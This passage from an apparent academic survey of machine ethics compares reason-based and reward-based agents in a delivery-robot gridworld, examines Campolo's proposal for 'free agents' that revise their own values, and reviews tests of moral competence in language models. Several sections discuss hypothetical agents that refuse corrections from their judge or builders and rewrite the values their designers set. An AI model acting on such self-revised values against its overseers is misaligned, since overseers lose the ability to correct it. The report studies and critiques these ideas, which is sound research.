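The reason-based agent detected a conflict between its duties 44 times and pushed somebody 44 times, so the pushes followed from the priority it had learned. It made fewer rescues only because it often delivered the parcel before the stroller fell in, and delivery ended the episode.

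The reward-based agent handled the dilemma better by waiting one step for the person on the bridge to move on, and it still reached the drowning person in time. With a discount factor of 0.9, one step of delay reduces the value of a rescue by a tenth, whereas a push carries a penalty of a full point. Nobody has to get hurt in this version of the bridge scenario. The duties conflict only because one of them requires the fastest possible rescue. That requirement leaves a single permitted action in every state, so the reason-based agent could not consider waiting.

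Dargasz replies that the reward-based agent had overfitted: it had learned details of this one simulation that might not hold elsewhere. Through repetition it had learned how long a person stays afloat and where the stroller would fall in, and it went there to wait. In a real city, a robot that relied on such details might stand on a bridge while somebody drowned sooner than it expected. The judge did not know the drowning time, so the priority it taught could not depend on it.

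This is a good argument against training an agent in one fixed world, but a less convincing one against rewards. Dargasz accepts that training with varied drowning times could prevent this kind of overfitting. She could not test that because Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' method does not work in random environments. Her two agents also used different types of neural network, so some of the differences between the agents may have nothing to do with reasons.

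She did test the reason-based agent in random worlds, without retraining it. Each of these 1,000 trials began in the dilemma, and a collision pushed the person off the bridge half the time:

| Chance of drowning at each step | Successful rescues | Pushes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 761 | 456 |
| 11% | 719 | 458 |
| 30% | 413 | 450 |

The agent made the same choice throughout, which Dargasz counts as moral robustness. She is right that a rise from 10% to 11% should not reverse a moral decision. But the agent would have made the same choice at 90%, because its facts include no probabilities. At 30%, it pushed people into the water more often than it completed a rescue, and Dargasz concedes that such results make the priority harder to accept.

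### Good reasons and bad behaviour

The agent's rules determine its duties, but networks determine how it carries them out, so its behaviour can differ from the judge's interpretation of a duty. For Dargasz's judge, the duty not to push anyone meant staying off an occupied bridge, much as Baum and colleagues had originally described it. The guard network had learned only to avoid the push itself, so the agent would walk onto the bridge and stop right next to the person. The duty to rescue meant helping whoever had fallen in first, but the agent went to the nearest person.

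The judge objected in both cases, but its feedback can only name a duty and a reason. The agent already had those, so it ignored the correction. The judge had no way to indicate that the agent had misunderstood what the duty required.

A more serious failure occurred in a world with two bridges, where a motionless person blocked the left one. Dargasz first trained the delivery network without the shield, and it learned to go left. When she switched the shield on, the agent kept trying to enter the left bridge and delivered nothing in 1,000 episodes. After she trained the network with the shield on, the agent delivered every parcel.

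She then moved the motionless person to the right bridge. The agent pushed people off in 438 of 1,000 episodes and detected no conflict. Its rule against pushing had not changed, but the guard network had never learned that stepping onto the right bridge was dangerous, so the shield let the action through. Retraining only the guard network stopped the pushes but reduced deliveries to 586, because the delivery network still headed for the right bridge. Retraining both networks solved the problem.

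The reason-based agent's skills can also overfit, even if its priorities do not. When Dargasz moved the place where people fall in, the agent went to the old spot and made a rescue in only 99 of the 396 episodes that required one. The reward-based agent did worse after the same change, making a rescue in 61 of 791. Repairing it took a new moral weight and another 30,000 training episodes, while the reason-based agent needed only a new rescue network, which took 7,000.

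This modular design may be the agent's clearest practical advantage. On a larger map with three bridges and four people, the reason-based agent still delivered every parcel and pushed people only in the 40 conflicts it detected. The program that calculates the moral weight for the other agent reached its two-hour time limit without finishing.

### Letting consequences back in

Dargasz acknowledges that a strict order of duties can produce fanatical behaviour. In one of her simulations, a person is stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning. The agent could take a slightly longer route and deliver its parcel on the way, which many of us would find acceptable. Instead, it always takes the shortest route to the person, because any moral duty outranks the delivery. The reward-based agent does the same, because its moral weight is large enough to rule out the detour.

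To make the order less rigid, Dargasz suggests using another part of Horty's theory, in which rules can change the priority of other rules. The agent would check whether some action *a* pushes nobody and still leaves a good enough prospect of rescue:

$$\exists a \in A_{\text{safe}}: \; \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{rescue}} \mid s, a] > \tau$$

If there is such an action, the rule against pushing takes priority over the rescue; otherwise, the rescue takes priority. Suppose a rescue is worth 1, ignoring discounting, and the agent needs three steps to reach the drowning person, or four if it waits. If the chance of drowning is 10% per step, waiting leaves a 0.9⁴ = 66% chance of success. With a threshold $\tau$ of 0.6, the agent waits. If the chance of drowning is 30% per step, waiting leaves a 24% chance, so the agent goes at once and may push the person on the bridge.

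This rule depends only on how likely the rescue is to succeed after waiting, not on how much the agent gains by hurrying. If the chance of drowning were 90% per step, the agent would push a bystander even though hurrying would only raise the chance of rescue from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

Dargasz calls $\tau$ an ethical hyperparameter and thinks the moral judge, rather than the programmer, should set it. It would at least appear in the rule, where people could see it and argue about it. But it is still a number used to trade one duty against another, which was the objection to moral rewards. Once consequences count, the advantage of reasons over rewards is that the trade-off is easier to see.

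She also considers splitting the duty to rescue in two. Saving people before they drown would come first, not pushing anyone second, and getting people out quickly third. If it had time, the agent would wait for the bridge to clear. It would still help somebody who was stuck but safe. This matches what most people would want rather well, but the agent would need to estimate how much time is left.

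### Whose reasons are they?

This agent, like its simplified version in the introduction, chooses for a reason in the functional sense. People can also watch it choose, because Dargasz's program draws the rules as a graph and highlights the facts that hold and the duties that bind the agent.

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026), a later proposal that also builds on Horty's logic, goes further. It claims that inferences from reasons are themselves explicit justifications, because they show which considerations the system weighed and how it balanced them. This is true of how the agent arrives at a duty, but less true of what it then does about that duty. In the 438 episodes on the right bridge, for example, someone who inspected only the rules would have found nothing wrong.

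The agent's justification is also only as good as the reasons it has learned. Baum and colleagues distinguish between internal justification, in which the reasons the agent has support its action, and external justification, in which the reasons that really exist support it. The agent is designed for internal justification and depends on the judge for external justification. If the judge did not care about people on bridges, the agent would never learn the rule against pushing them. It would then knock them into the water, with internal but not external justification.

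Dargasz thinks access to this power should be limited. She suggests that groups could appoint the judge through voting or public deliberation, that ethicists could take part, and that the agent could start with some widely accepted reasons. She warns that relying on public opinion might commit the designers to ethical relativism without their noticing, since whatever most people approve of would then count as right.

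The designer restricts the judge in turn. A correction must name one of the facts that the labelling function reports, so the judge can teach the agent only about people on the bridge and people in the water. The judge cannot cite other facts that may well matter morally, such as that the person on the bridge cannot swim or has shouted to the robot to push past.

In Dargasz's version, the designer also had to build and train the rescue and guard networks before the agent learned either rule. She admits that this conflicts with the aim of learning new reasons from feedback, and hopes that later versions will add networks as new duties arise. For now, the agent learns from the judge only how to connect two facts to two duties and rank the duties.

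### Can an agent respond to reasons and still be autonomous?

Some philosophers think this dependence on other people is a problem for artificial agents in general. In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) argues that a moral agent must respond adequately to moral reasons and must also be autonomous, because otherwise it cannot be responsible for what it does. On this view, the agent needs intentional states (states that are about something, such as beliefs and aims) but not consciousness. Gudmunsen defines intentional states by their function and thinks many artificial agents already have them.

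It is hard for a machine to meet both main conditions, responsiveness to moral reasons and autonomy, at once. Gudmunsen accepts that a machine could in principle respond to moral reasons. But it would normally do so through moral deference, adopting other people's moral views instead of forming its own, and an agent that relies on deference is not responsible. Designed agents also generally lack autonomy, although some kinds of design might produce it. The thesis therefore recommends evolving artificial moral agents over designing them.

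The agent on the bridge responds to moral reasons because it defers to a judge. It adopts every rule and priority in the judge's corrections, and ignores a correction only if it already follows the rule it contains. Without the judge it would be no more autonomous, since it has no other way to acquire a reason. If its builders let it make up rules at random, it would depend less on other people, but its rules would have no connection with morality.

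One could reply that children also get their first moral reasons from somebody else, and we do not usually conclude that they lack autonomy as adults. The agent, too, applies its rules without help after training. But an adult can come to think that their parents had the wrong priorities, whereas this agent can change its order of duties only if the judge tells it to.

A better reply is that judging may not require autonomy of this kind. Gudmunsen's conditions are for moral agency, which includes responsibility, but someone can judge by a standard that others have set, as a magistrate does when she applies laws she did not write. The agent could therefore judge, in the sense of choosing for represented reasons, without meeting Gudmunsen's conditions. The comparison is generous to the agent, however, because a magistrate can notice that a law fits a case badly and often has to decide what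 its words cover. The agent does not have to decide whether somebody counts as being in the water, since the labelling function fixes that in advance.

Gudmunsen does not rule out every kind of design, so one could also try to build an agent that questions its corrections. It might compare a new priority with what the judge had taught it before and ask for an explanation if the two conflicted. This would be a modest improvement, because the agent would still be checking corrections against the judge's earlier answers. An agent that could refuse a correction would be more autonomous, but it would give up some of the direct control over priorities that Dargasz considers a major advantage of her approach. Its builders would surely want to overrule it if it refused to learn that it should rescue people from the water.

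## Agents that revise their own standard of value

Michele Campolo, an independent researcher, wants to build an agent that could refuse a correction for good reasons. He asks readers to imagine that AI already existed in 1500, when many people approved of witch hunts. The goal is a machine that can tell these people witch hunts are a terrible idea and convincingly explain why. Training it on their verdicts or letting them appoint its moral judge would be no use.

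In a 2023 post called *Free agents*, Campolo proposes an agent that starts with values its designer chose and later changes them by reasoning. Such an agent would meet the most demanding condition for judging in this report's introduction, but Campolo gives neither code nor a complete blueprint, and his later posts describe no trained free agent or dilemma environment. In *Ongoing project on moral AI*, which introduces a series of these posts, he expects later ones to become more algorithmic and eventually to report experiments. The closest precedent he cites is a 2005 architecture by Manzotti and Tagliasco, in which perception influences what a robot tries to do as well as how it does it. He notes that their results resemble classical conditioning, which falls far short of reasoning about values.

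### Obeying good rules

Campolo rejects any agent that only optimises a metric given by its designer, whether a reward, a loss or a utility function. He argues that an agent merely executing somebody else's instructions can hardly be said to understand good and bad. In his view, even if those instructions were moral rules, such as "do not harm any human", and the agent followed them perfectly, its behaviour would still rest on the designer's understanding of good and bad rather than its own.

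The first step is too hasty, since a magistrate can understand laws that others wrote. The second step is better because it concerns where the standard comes from. But the same objection applies to a free agent, whose first values also come from its designer, just as ours come from evolution and upbringing. The argument therefore works only if reasoning can make a standard the agent's own even though the agent inherited its starting point.

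Campolo also argues on practical grounds that an agent that follows a moral code is only as good as the code, which someone with enough technical skill can replace with a worse one. He expects a free agent to be harder to misuse, because its conduct would depend on many beliefs that support one another and come from its own experience. He admits that this would also make the agent harder for well-meaning engineers to adjust.

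### World model, evaluation and workspace

A free agent learns a model of its world by perceiving and acting. Campolo pictures the model as a graph, with a point for every state of the world and an arrow for every action that leads from one state to another. The agent adds points and arrows as it explores, and each point has a number attached to it:

$$G = (V, E), \qquad f: V \to \mathbb{R}$$

Here *V* is the set of states, *E* is the set of arrows, and *f* is the evaluation, which gives each state a value. Over time the agent tends to move towards states with higher values. The designer chooses the initial evaluation, which plays the part that pleasure and pain play in animals. So far, the description would fit an ordinary reinforcement learner.

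The design adds a second environment inside the agent, a workspace where it performs mental actions. A mental action might copy part of a stored state into the workspace, alter it, compare it with something else, or save the result. The agent learns these actions much as it learns to move around, by trying them and seeing what they do. Sequences of mental actions amount to reasoning, which can help the agent find a shorter route and can also change *f*.

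Campolo wants the agent to learn most of its reasoning because a designer who wrote the rules of inference would have to provide enough of them for every dilemma the agent might face. He contrasts this with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that starts with a probability for every possible environment and revises these probabilities by a fixed rule. AIXI works out how to get reward but does not evaluate whether reward is worth pursuing. A free agent would use its learned skills to evaluate that too.

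The new evaluation depends on the old one, on what the agent knows (*K*), and on how it reasons ($\rho$):

$$f_{\text{new}} = U(f_{\text{old}}, K, \rho)$$

Campolo describes this dependence in words and leaves the update *U* unspecified, which is where most of the difficulty lies.

### One update, step by step

The delivery robot can illustrate what *U* would have to do. In this invented version, the designer gives a value of 10 to states in which the parcel arrives on time and 0 to states in which it is late. To make the robot look after itself, the designer also subtracts 20 from any state in which the robot is damaged and unable to move, which has happened once, when a car knocked it over.

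The robot now comes across an injured person. Driving on leads to a state worth 10 and stopping leads to a state worth 0, so it is about to drive on. Before it does, it takes some mental actions:

1. It copies the state it is heading for into the workspace: parcel on time, person on the ground, unable to move, calling for help.
2. It searches its memory for similar states and finds its own accident: robot on the ground, unable to move, calling for help.
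3. It compares the two and finds that the main difference is who is on the ground.
4. It applies a rule of thumb from route planning, where it learned to ignore details that make no difference to the problem, such as the colour of a parcel. It concludes that being hurt and stranded is bad, whoever it happens to.
5. It subtracts 20 from every state in which anyone is hurt and stranded.

Driving on would now lead to a state worth 10 − 20 = −10, so the robot stops. The rewarded robot in the introduction also stops, but here no designer decided that an injured stranger was worth 20 points. A payment of 30 would still make this robot drive on (30 − 20 = 10), but unlike the rewarded robot, it could then consider whether the payment should matter.

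The outcome depends on step 4. The robot lost points only when it was hurt itself, so it could just as well have concluded that other people's accidents do not matter. Nothing it learned from planning routes would show that this conclusion was worse.

The update also looks like a mistake by the robot's old values, since the robot loses 10 points for every person it stops to help. If the robot foresaw this, it would have a reason not to reflect. Campolo partly recognises the problem. He thinks an agent would have no incentive to remove a mechanism that aligns its actions with its new beliefs about value, unless keeping the mechanism strongly conflicted with its initial evaluation, as it might for a robot built to deliver parcels.

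### From a belief about value to an action

A robot might also conclude that helping strangers is good and still drive past one who needs help. Followers of Hume would expect this if the conclusion is only a belief, because they hold that beliefs alone don't motivate action.

Campolo replies with a story about a robot whose programmers gave it fixed rules for action. For fun, they also gave it a rule that makes it believe, once it has seen yellow, that yellow is the most important colour. This belief about value has no effect at first, but the robot also has a mechanism that compares its actions with such beliefs. When the mechanism detects a conflict, it stores an action that fits the belief, makes the robot take that action the next time the situation arises, and then overwrites the old rule. So on New Year's Eve, the robot chooses yellow shoes instead of red ones.

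Every part of this process is automatic, yet the robot acts on a belief about what is important. To get a free agent, Campolo would replace the silly rule about yellow with conclusions the agent reaches by learned reasoning. The story explains how a belief could control what a machine does, but it does not refute the Humeans, because the programmers had to install the mechanism that gives the belief that control.

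In a theoretical post from 2026, written mostly at a seminar called AFFINE, he describes the change in another way. He borrows the word "wanton" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for a creature that has desires but does not care which of them moves it. Several forces act on a wanton, such as reflexes, habits and emotions. Each force gives every available action a number, and the wanton takes the action with the highest total. One of the forces is what seems worth doing to the wanton, and reasoning can change it. With invented numbers for the delivery robot, it might look like this:

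| | Drive on | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | 5 | 1 |
| What seems worth doing, without reasoning | 4 | 0 |
| What seems worth doing, after reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Total without reasoning | 9 | 1 |
| Total after reasoning | 5 | 8 |

Campolo counts general reasoning as the main cause of an action if the agent would have acted differently without it and no other force has the same effect. The robot passes this test because it would drive on if its reasoning were removed, but would still stop if the habit were removed. The definition is useful because an experimenter could apply it to a real system by switching off one component at a time.

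He argues that a wanton that can reason will sooner or later notice that several forces determine its actions, and that one of them depends on its own reasoning. It may wonder whether this reasoning is any good, or whether it would do better to act on instinct. To answer, it will use heuristics it learned for other purposes, such as thinking longer when that reduces a relevant uncertainty. He expects it to conclude that it is best to do what seems most worth doing according to reliable ways of finding that out. It then has a preference about which force should move it, so it is no longer a wanton.

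Preferring to act on reliable reasoning does not by itself make an agent moral, since a careful burglar may have the same preference. The moral part comes from the assumption that, with enough knowledge and reasoning, agents of this kind agree that reducing suffering and promoting wellbeing are among the things most worth doing. The 2026 post does not argue for this assumption. It also contains no formal account of the reasoning involved, although Campolo hopes someone could eventually turn his main claim into a theorem.

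### Would enough knowledge make an agent moral?

He had defended a stronger version of the assumption in a 2025 post, *With enough knowledge, any conscious agent acts morally*, though he calls the argument speculative. He defines a conscious agent as one that can feel good or bad and can tell what it does from what happens to it. He defines knowledge as whatever comes from experience and from reasoning about experience. An agent acts morally, in his sense, if it takes other beings' experiences into account fairly impartially because it has learned through its own reasoning that they matter. A child who behaves well only because she cannot bear to upset her parents is not acting morally by this definition.

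The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. True beliefs usually help an agent to get what it wants. It therefore learns which ways of forming beliefs are reliable, and learns to act on the results. Campolo calls this acting rationally.
2. The agent knows from experience what suffering is like, and it learns that others can feel something similar.
3. To a rational agent that knows this, suffering seems important no matter who is suffering, and good and bad experiences seem to matter more than anything else.
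4. A rational agent does what it knows to be better, so it also acts to prevent the suffering of others.

The third step is the weakest. Campolo supports it with a thought experiment in which you will suffer greatly unless you press a button. You feel no fear while you decide, and you know that the suffering would do you no good. Most people would press the button. In a second version, a stranger will suffer instead. You will feel no guilt if you do nothing and no sympathy if the stranger suffers. Campolo thinks that if you still press the button, you do so by much the same reasoning as before.

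But the readers who answer have ordinary human sympathies. Even if they accept that they would feel nothing in the story, they still use those sympathies to judge it. We can learn something about people from their answers, but very little about a mind that never had such feelings.

Another problem is that "better" changes meaning between the first step and the last. Campolo illustrates rational action with a caveman who throws two stones at a wall and keeps the more resistant one because it is better for making a tool. "Better" here means better for a purpose the caveman already has. In the fourth step, preventing a stranger's suffering is supposed to be better whatever the agent's purposes are. An agent can know that pressing the button is better for the stranger without learning anything about what it should do itself.

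Campolo argues that even if a rational agent concludes that nothing matters, it should still allow for being wrong. It loses nothing by acting morally if nothing matters, and may gain a lot if something does. This resembles the calculation that Ecoffet and Lehman rejected because it depends on the scale of each theory's numbers. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.9 in nihilism and 0.09 in the view that suffering matters, which gives helping somebody a value of 100. Its remaining credence of 0.01 is in the view that piling up grains of sand matters most, which gives doing so a value of 10,000. Helping scores 0.09 × 100 = 9 and piling up sand scores 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. The agent therefore piles up sand, although it finds the view that suffering matters nine times as plausible.

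The phrase "with enough knowledge" also makes the claim hard to refute. When Campolo considers people who behave cruelly, he replies that they have nowhere near the knowledge he has in mind, and wonders how they would act after a week of going through the worst experiences any human has ever had. A critic of his earlier post suspected that sociopaths who learn to understand other people's values may just become better at manipulating those people. But Campolo accepts that if people built many different AIs and none of them ever acted morally without moral directives, that would be evidence that he is wrong. He thinks it is too early to judge because there has been little progress towards agents that are conscious or resemble conscious ones.

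He also makes the more cautious claim that some agents, including at least some people, act morally once they know enough. This is much easier to believe, and he thinks the practical advice would be almost the same. But a designer would then have to find out what distinguishes these agents from the rest.

### What language models say matters

Campolo's own evidence from existing systems comes from only about 20 to 30 exchanges with language models, which he reported in April 2026 in *Language models know what matters and the foundations of ethics better than you*. He qualifies the title with a "maybe" in the first line and calls the findings preliminary. He asked several models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, whether anything matters and is worth doing something about. His prompts told them to be rational and unbiased and to rely on evidence. They tended to answer that some things matter,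 and to base this on suffering, wellbeing and consciousness. When he asked only "Does anything matter?", the answers were more nihilistic or existentialist.

In one conversation, he used Gemini's conclusion about what matters to steer its later answers. This is the closest he has come in practice to an update of the evaluation. However, a person still chose the question and decided whether to apply the answer, and Gemini received no further training.

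The models may agree because developers train them to be helpful and harmless. Campolo doubts that this is the main cause, because a version of Mistral that was willing to explain how to build a bomb gave much the same answers. He finds it harder to dismiss the possibility that the answers are an average of the moral philosophy in the training data. If they are, he accepts that these prompts cannot reveal what people will come to think matters most in a few decades. The prompts would then not help with the witch hunt problem, because a model trained on the books of 1500 would give the average opinion of that time.

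Agents that agree about what matters can still disagree widely about what to do. Tlaie (2024) gave a selection of ethical dilemmas to several leading language models. All the proprietary models were mostly utilitarian, while the open-weight models were mostly closer to values-based ethics. Both approaches are compatible with the view that suffering is bad, but an agent in a dilemma needs more than that view to choose, because somebody suffers whichever option it takes.

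Campolo suggests training a model from scratch on different data to tell whether it is reasoning or repeating what it has read. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used this method to study how text about AI systems affects a model's tendency to behave well or badly, pretraining a set of 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in that text. A similar experiment could leave out moral philosophy and check whether the resulting model still puts suffering first. This would be informative but hard to do cleanly, because novels, court reports and advice columns are also full of moral opinions, and a model that had read none of them would know very little about people.

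### Does the starting point decide the result?

If a free agent's conclusions follow from its first values, then its designer has chosen the conclusions too. Suppose the designer of the invented robot had subtracted 5 points for being hurt and stranded, instead of 20. The robot goes through the same five steps and reaches the same belief, that such accidents are bad whoever they happen to. But driving on is now worth 10 − 5 = 5 points, so it leaves the injured person behind. The two robots reason equally well and differ only in the penalty their designer chose.

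One critic told Campolo that he considered the initial evaluation extremely central, and asked whether Campolo expected all agents to converge. Campolo answered that he expects some convergence but does not know how much. The more agents converge in experiments, the less their starting values will interest him. This is sensible, but the objection remains unanswered until somebody runs the experiments. In the 2025 post, Campolo also allows that an agent rewarded for selfishness may need more time, more experience or external guidance before it acts morally. If it needs guidance, it depends on something like the moral judge that a free agent was supposed to do without.

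He illustrates a similar danger in people with Alfred, who grows up in a sect that censors every outside idea and shapes even the way he reasons. Alfred believes he is immune to bias but is more closed-minded than most small children. An AI trained on a moral code might be in the same position. If someone asks whether it endorses the code, it has to answer using values that the code helped to form.

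Another critic pointed out that the proposal does not specify what the agent should treat as evidence about morality. If moral truths are the same everywhere, at least one of two cultures that disagree must be mistaken, but if moral truths depend on culture, the disagreement is what the agent needs to know. The agent cannot tell how much to learn from its upbringing until it settles this question, which philosophers have debated for thousands of years.

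Campolo replies that both may be partly true. Perhaps it is true everywhere that reducing pain for everyone is better than maximising it, while other moral claims depend on culture. He proposes training agents in different environments with different initial biases and looking for overlap in their conclusions. But overlap would be good evidence only if the agents had reached their conclusions independently. If they all learned from the same library, their agreement might only reflect what was in it.

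He adds that an agent with no direct access to moral truth might have to rely on human intuitions because they are the most reliable available. This is a big concession, since many human intuitions in 1500 supported witch-hunting.

Campolo is optimistic partly because he agrees with the philosopher Michael Huemer that societies have moved towards recognising people as equals and opposing gratuitous violence, and that this was no accident. A critic replied that people will describe almost any change towards their own values as progress, so in a world of growing oppression somebody could write an article celebrating the growth of loyalty. Campolo answers that many ethicists in that world would still object, whereas few in ours complain that we have become less patriotic. He admits that this does not completely rule out random drift in values.

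### The same agent as a maximiser

A third critic asked how a free agent differs from one that maximises expected utility, except that we cannot easily predict how its values will change. The designer fixes the procedure by which the agent updates its values, so the agent may still only be carrying out a design. If so, the designer's problem has only shifted from finding a safe set of values to finding a safe way of learning them, a problem many alignment researchers already work on.

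Campolo accepts that, in theory, one could describe the whole process as optimising a single fixed function. But one could also describe it as particles obeying the laws of physics, and he thinks it may be more useful to describe it as a change of values. His example is a language model trained to minimise a loss *L*. Someone tells the model what *L* is, asks which loss would have produced a more moral model, and trains a new model to minimise that loss instead. If the person and the model together count as one agent, that agent has used its own reasoning to replace its objective.

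This is a good reply to the simplest version of the objection. For any agent, we can define a function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. The agent always maximises this function, and a stone rolling downhill maximises one defined the same way. But we can write the function only once we know what the agent does, so it doesn't explain the agent's behaviour. The designer of the rewarded delivery robot fixed its measure in advance, whereas nobody does this for a free agent's revised evaluation.

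The objection is harder to answer when it concerns how the agent learns to reason. Campolo says that reward is an important factor in learning to use the workspace, so the first evaluation trains the reasoning that is later supposed to revise that evaluation. Training might therefore favour reasoning that serves the original values. It could produce an agent that never questions them, or one that is good at finding arguments for keeping them. The loss function example avoids this problem only because a person asks for a more moral loss, so the wish to improve comes from outside the model.

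The critic is also right that someone has to choose the updating procedure without knowing where it will lead. Campolo accepts that the agent may end up valuing something its designer did not have in mind, and welcomes this because it leaves room for moral progress. He limits the danger by separating freedom of thought from freedom of action. An agent that thinks freely could be as restricted as a chatbot that can answer only yes or no, so it could condemn witch hunts but not act against them.

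### Worlds too simple to reward thinking

Whether an agent learns to reason depends on its environment. Campolo imagines a world so simple that thinking gives an agent no advantage over following the basic rules it was given. The agent would probably never learn to reason, and would keep pursuing its original reward without ever updating its evaluation.

Suppose a researcher added mental actions to the PushOrSwitch gridworld, each taking one timestep. With the smaller step penalty, walking straight to the green square earns 99.5 points, and thinking for five steps first reduces this to 99.0. An agent that has practised in the same layout for a million steps has already learned the route, so thinking only lowers its score, and training will tend to eliminate the thinking steps.

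Now suppose that the layout changes in every episode and that one of two routes is always blocked. An agent that chooses by habit arrives in half the episodes and runs out of time in the rest, so it earns slightly less than 50 on average. If five steps of thought are enough to find the open route, an agent that thinks still earns 99.0.

Gridworlds are useful to designers of dilemma environments because they are easy to control, but an agent may learn to reason about a dilemma only in a world too varied to control in the same way.

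The changing layout rewards thinking about routes, and an agent could become excellent at this without ever asking whether five deaths are worse than two. Campolo hopes that general reasoning skills will carry over from routes to moral questions, but he thinks something in the world also has to prompt moral thinking. A being that never felt pleasure or pain might never form the concepts of good and bad. A person who was the only living thing on Earth might form them but never apply them to anyone else.

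His candidates for the missing ingredient include language, empathy and the capacity for pain and pleasure. He also suggests drawing the agent's attention to its own behaviour, giving it something like an education in ethics, and asking it what matters. An education would probably work best, but it would also make success harder to interpret, because an agent that has read the ethicists and then says suffering is bad may only be repeating them.

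### How people learn morality

Campolo expects free agents to become moral much as people do. On his account, people learn to use a mental sketchpad, where they can replay a tune or imagine moving an object, partly because using it brings rewards. Language and culture let people put abstract ideas on it as well. People then notice patterns in their own behaviour, realise they could have acted for other ends, and begin to ask which ends are worth pursuing. He thinks moral thinking starts with these questions. People's answers overlap because they share evolved feelings such as empathy and have learned similar principles of reasoning.

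In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Learning*, Shaun Nichols (2026) looks for the beginnings much earlier in life. In one experiment, newborns cried more at a recording of another newborn crying than at an older baby's cry, a synthetic cry or white noise. In another study, six-month-olds often leaned towards or touched a crying baby. Nichols treats such responses, whether or not they are innate, as useful and perhaps necessary foundations for moral learning, and they appear long before a child could ask which ends are worth pursuing.

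Nichols also describes an experiment that closely resembles the button thought experiment. Researchers taught rhesus monkeys to pull a chain for food, then changed the apparatus so that the chain also shocked another monkey. Most of the monkeys consistently went hungry rather than shock the other one. Nichols suggests that they had come to associate the chain with the other monkey's shrieks, which requires no reasoning about whose pain matters. People who press the button for a stranger may have a similar aversion and reason about it only afterwards.

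Nichols introduces testimony, association, an innate moral faculty and statistical learning as the main explanations of moral learning, but not reflection on one's own ends. This need not contradict Campolo, because people could acquire their first norms in these ways and later revise them by reasoning. But the omission makes the human case a less reliable guide to machines. A language model learns its morality from human writing, which is a kind of testimony, but it has no early distress at another's crying for that testimony to build on.

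Human learning does not always lead to impartial concern either. Nichols reports that virtually every culture has moral prohibitions, but that cultures differ widely on whom the prohibitions protect. The Mbuti think it is wrong to steal from one another but acceptable to take from outsiders. People also distinguish between what others should not do and what they themselves are required to prevent. Campolo's toy model has no obvious place for this distinction, because it attaches values to states of the world and not to the agent's actions that produced them. In reply to a related criticism, he said that the agent could in theory develop an evaluation in which value depends on actions.

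His best example of reasoning that goes beyond feeling is some people's concern for the suffering of wild animals, even snakes and insects, which many of us find repulsive. He doubts that these people would stop caring altogether if they lost their empathy. They do seem to have revised their values against their instincts. But they extended to snakes a concern about suffering that they already had for people and pets, so we can learn less from their example about a machine that starts with no such concern.

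## Tests that separate judgement from approved answers

Large language models are trained on much of what people have written about right and wrong, so a good moral answer from one may be mere repetition. In February 2026, Julia Haas, who had earlier proposed moral gridworlds, published a roadmap in *Nature* with colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities. It describes how to test whether such models can handle moral questions or only sound as if they can.

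### Moral performance and moral competence

The roadmap distinguishes between moral performance in language models, which means producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence, which means producing them based on morally relevant considerations. The same distinction separated the delivery robots. Joshua May, a philosopher and one of Haas's co-authors, told the University of Alabama at Birmingham publication UAB Reporter (2026) that a model can perform well without understanding.

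Suppose two advisers both tell a father not to read his daughter's diary. One thinks she has a claim to privacy, and the other has noticed that clients like this answer. They perform the same in this case, but if the daughter then goes missing and the diary may reveal where she is, only the first adviser has a reason to reconsider.

Haas and colleagues call the difficulty of telling these advisers apart the facsimile problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the difficulty of assessing whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. A model trained on many discussions of the trolley problem could recommend pulling the lever as soon as the words "trolley" and "five people" appear. Asking for an explanation may not help, because those discussions also contain the usual reasons for pulling the lever.

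To predict what a careful judge would say about an unfamiliar case, a language model may have to pick out the same features of the case as the judge. The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone says in IBM Think's *The AI ethics illusion* that language models do not reason morally, because they predict the most plausible continuation of a prompt. But a model that works this way could still base its predictions on those features.

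*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also mentions a stronger kind of competence, which requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and which current models lack. Haas and colleagues' definition is less demanding and close to the functional sense of judging.

### Cases without a ready answer

Psychologists designed many moral test questions to reveal human biases, and both the questions and the commentary on them are already in language models' training data. Haas and colleagues therefore want new questions that counter models' ability to predict what we want to hear. UAB Reporter mentions one about artificial insemination in which a father becomes a half-brother. This could happen if the man's own father donated the sperm, making the man both the child's legal father and its half-brother. No relatives have had sex, but a discussion of this arrangement would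 use many of the same words as a discussion of incest, so a model that condemned it as incest would probably be responding to the wording.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) found in *Discerning What Matters* that language models generally did better than non-experts on standard moral scenarios. But several did worse than people on new cases in which the researchers had hidden the relevant features among irrelevant details.

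Longer reasoning does not necessarily solve the problem. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) tested 14 models on ordinary and absurd versions of the trolley problem. Asking for explicit reasoning often made the models more decisive, but also made them disagree more.

New cases have no answer key, so somebody has to decide which answers are good. Using another language model to grade them creates what *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) calls a bootstrapping problem, because the grader's moral competence is also in doubt.

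### Changing one feature at a time

One way to test for judgement is to compare a system's answers across related cases. Haas and colleagues recommend generating these cases from a template, varying some details that matter morally and some that do not. For example, lying to your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. A competent system should take the party into account and give the same answer whatever the day.

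*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* tests whether a model identifies the same features as morally relevant after changes that should not matter. Its cases cover different kinds of moral concern and social settings, from close relationships to distant ones.

Language models can be sensitive to irrelevant changes in how a question is presented. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could affect the answers. They conclude that earlier claims about the moral judgements of language models do not hold up. Haas and colleagues call this weakness brittleness, and cite models that gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or open-ended.

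A good test also has to include changes that should alter the answer, because a system that answers "no" to everything would pass a test of stability alone.

### A small test with a lever

Suppose a trolley is heading for five people, and a system can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track. The morally relevant feature is the number of people on the side track, which is 0, 2 or 7. The irrelevant feature is the colour of the lever, which is blue or yellow. (Red would be a poor choice because it can signal danger.) This makes six cases, and everything else stays the same. The table lists five possible patterns of answers:

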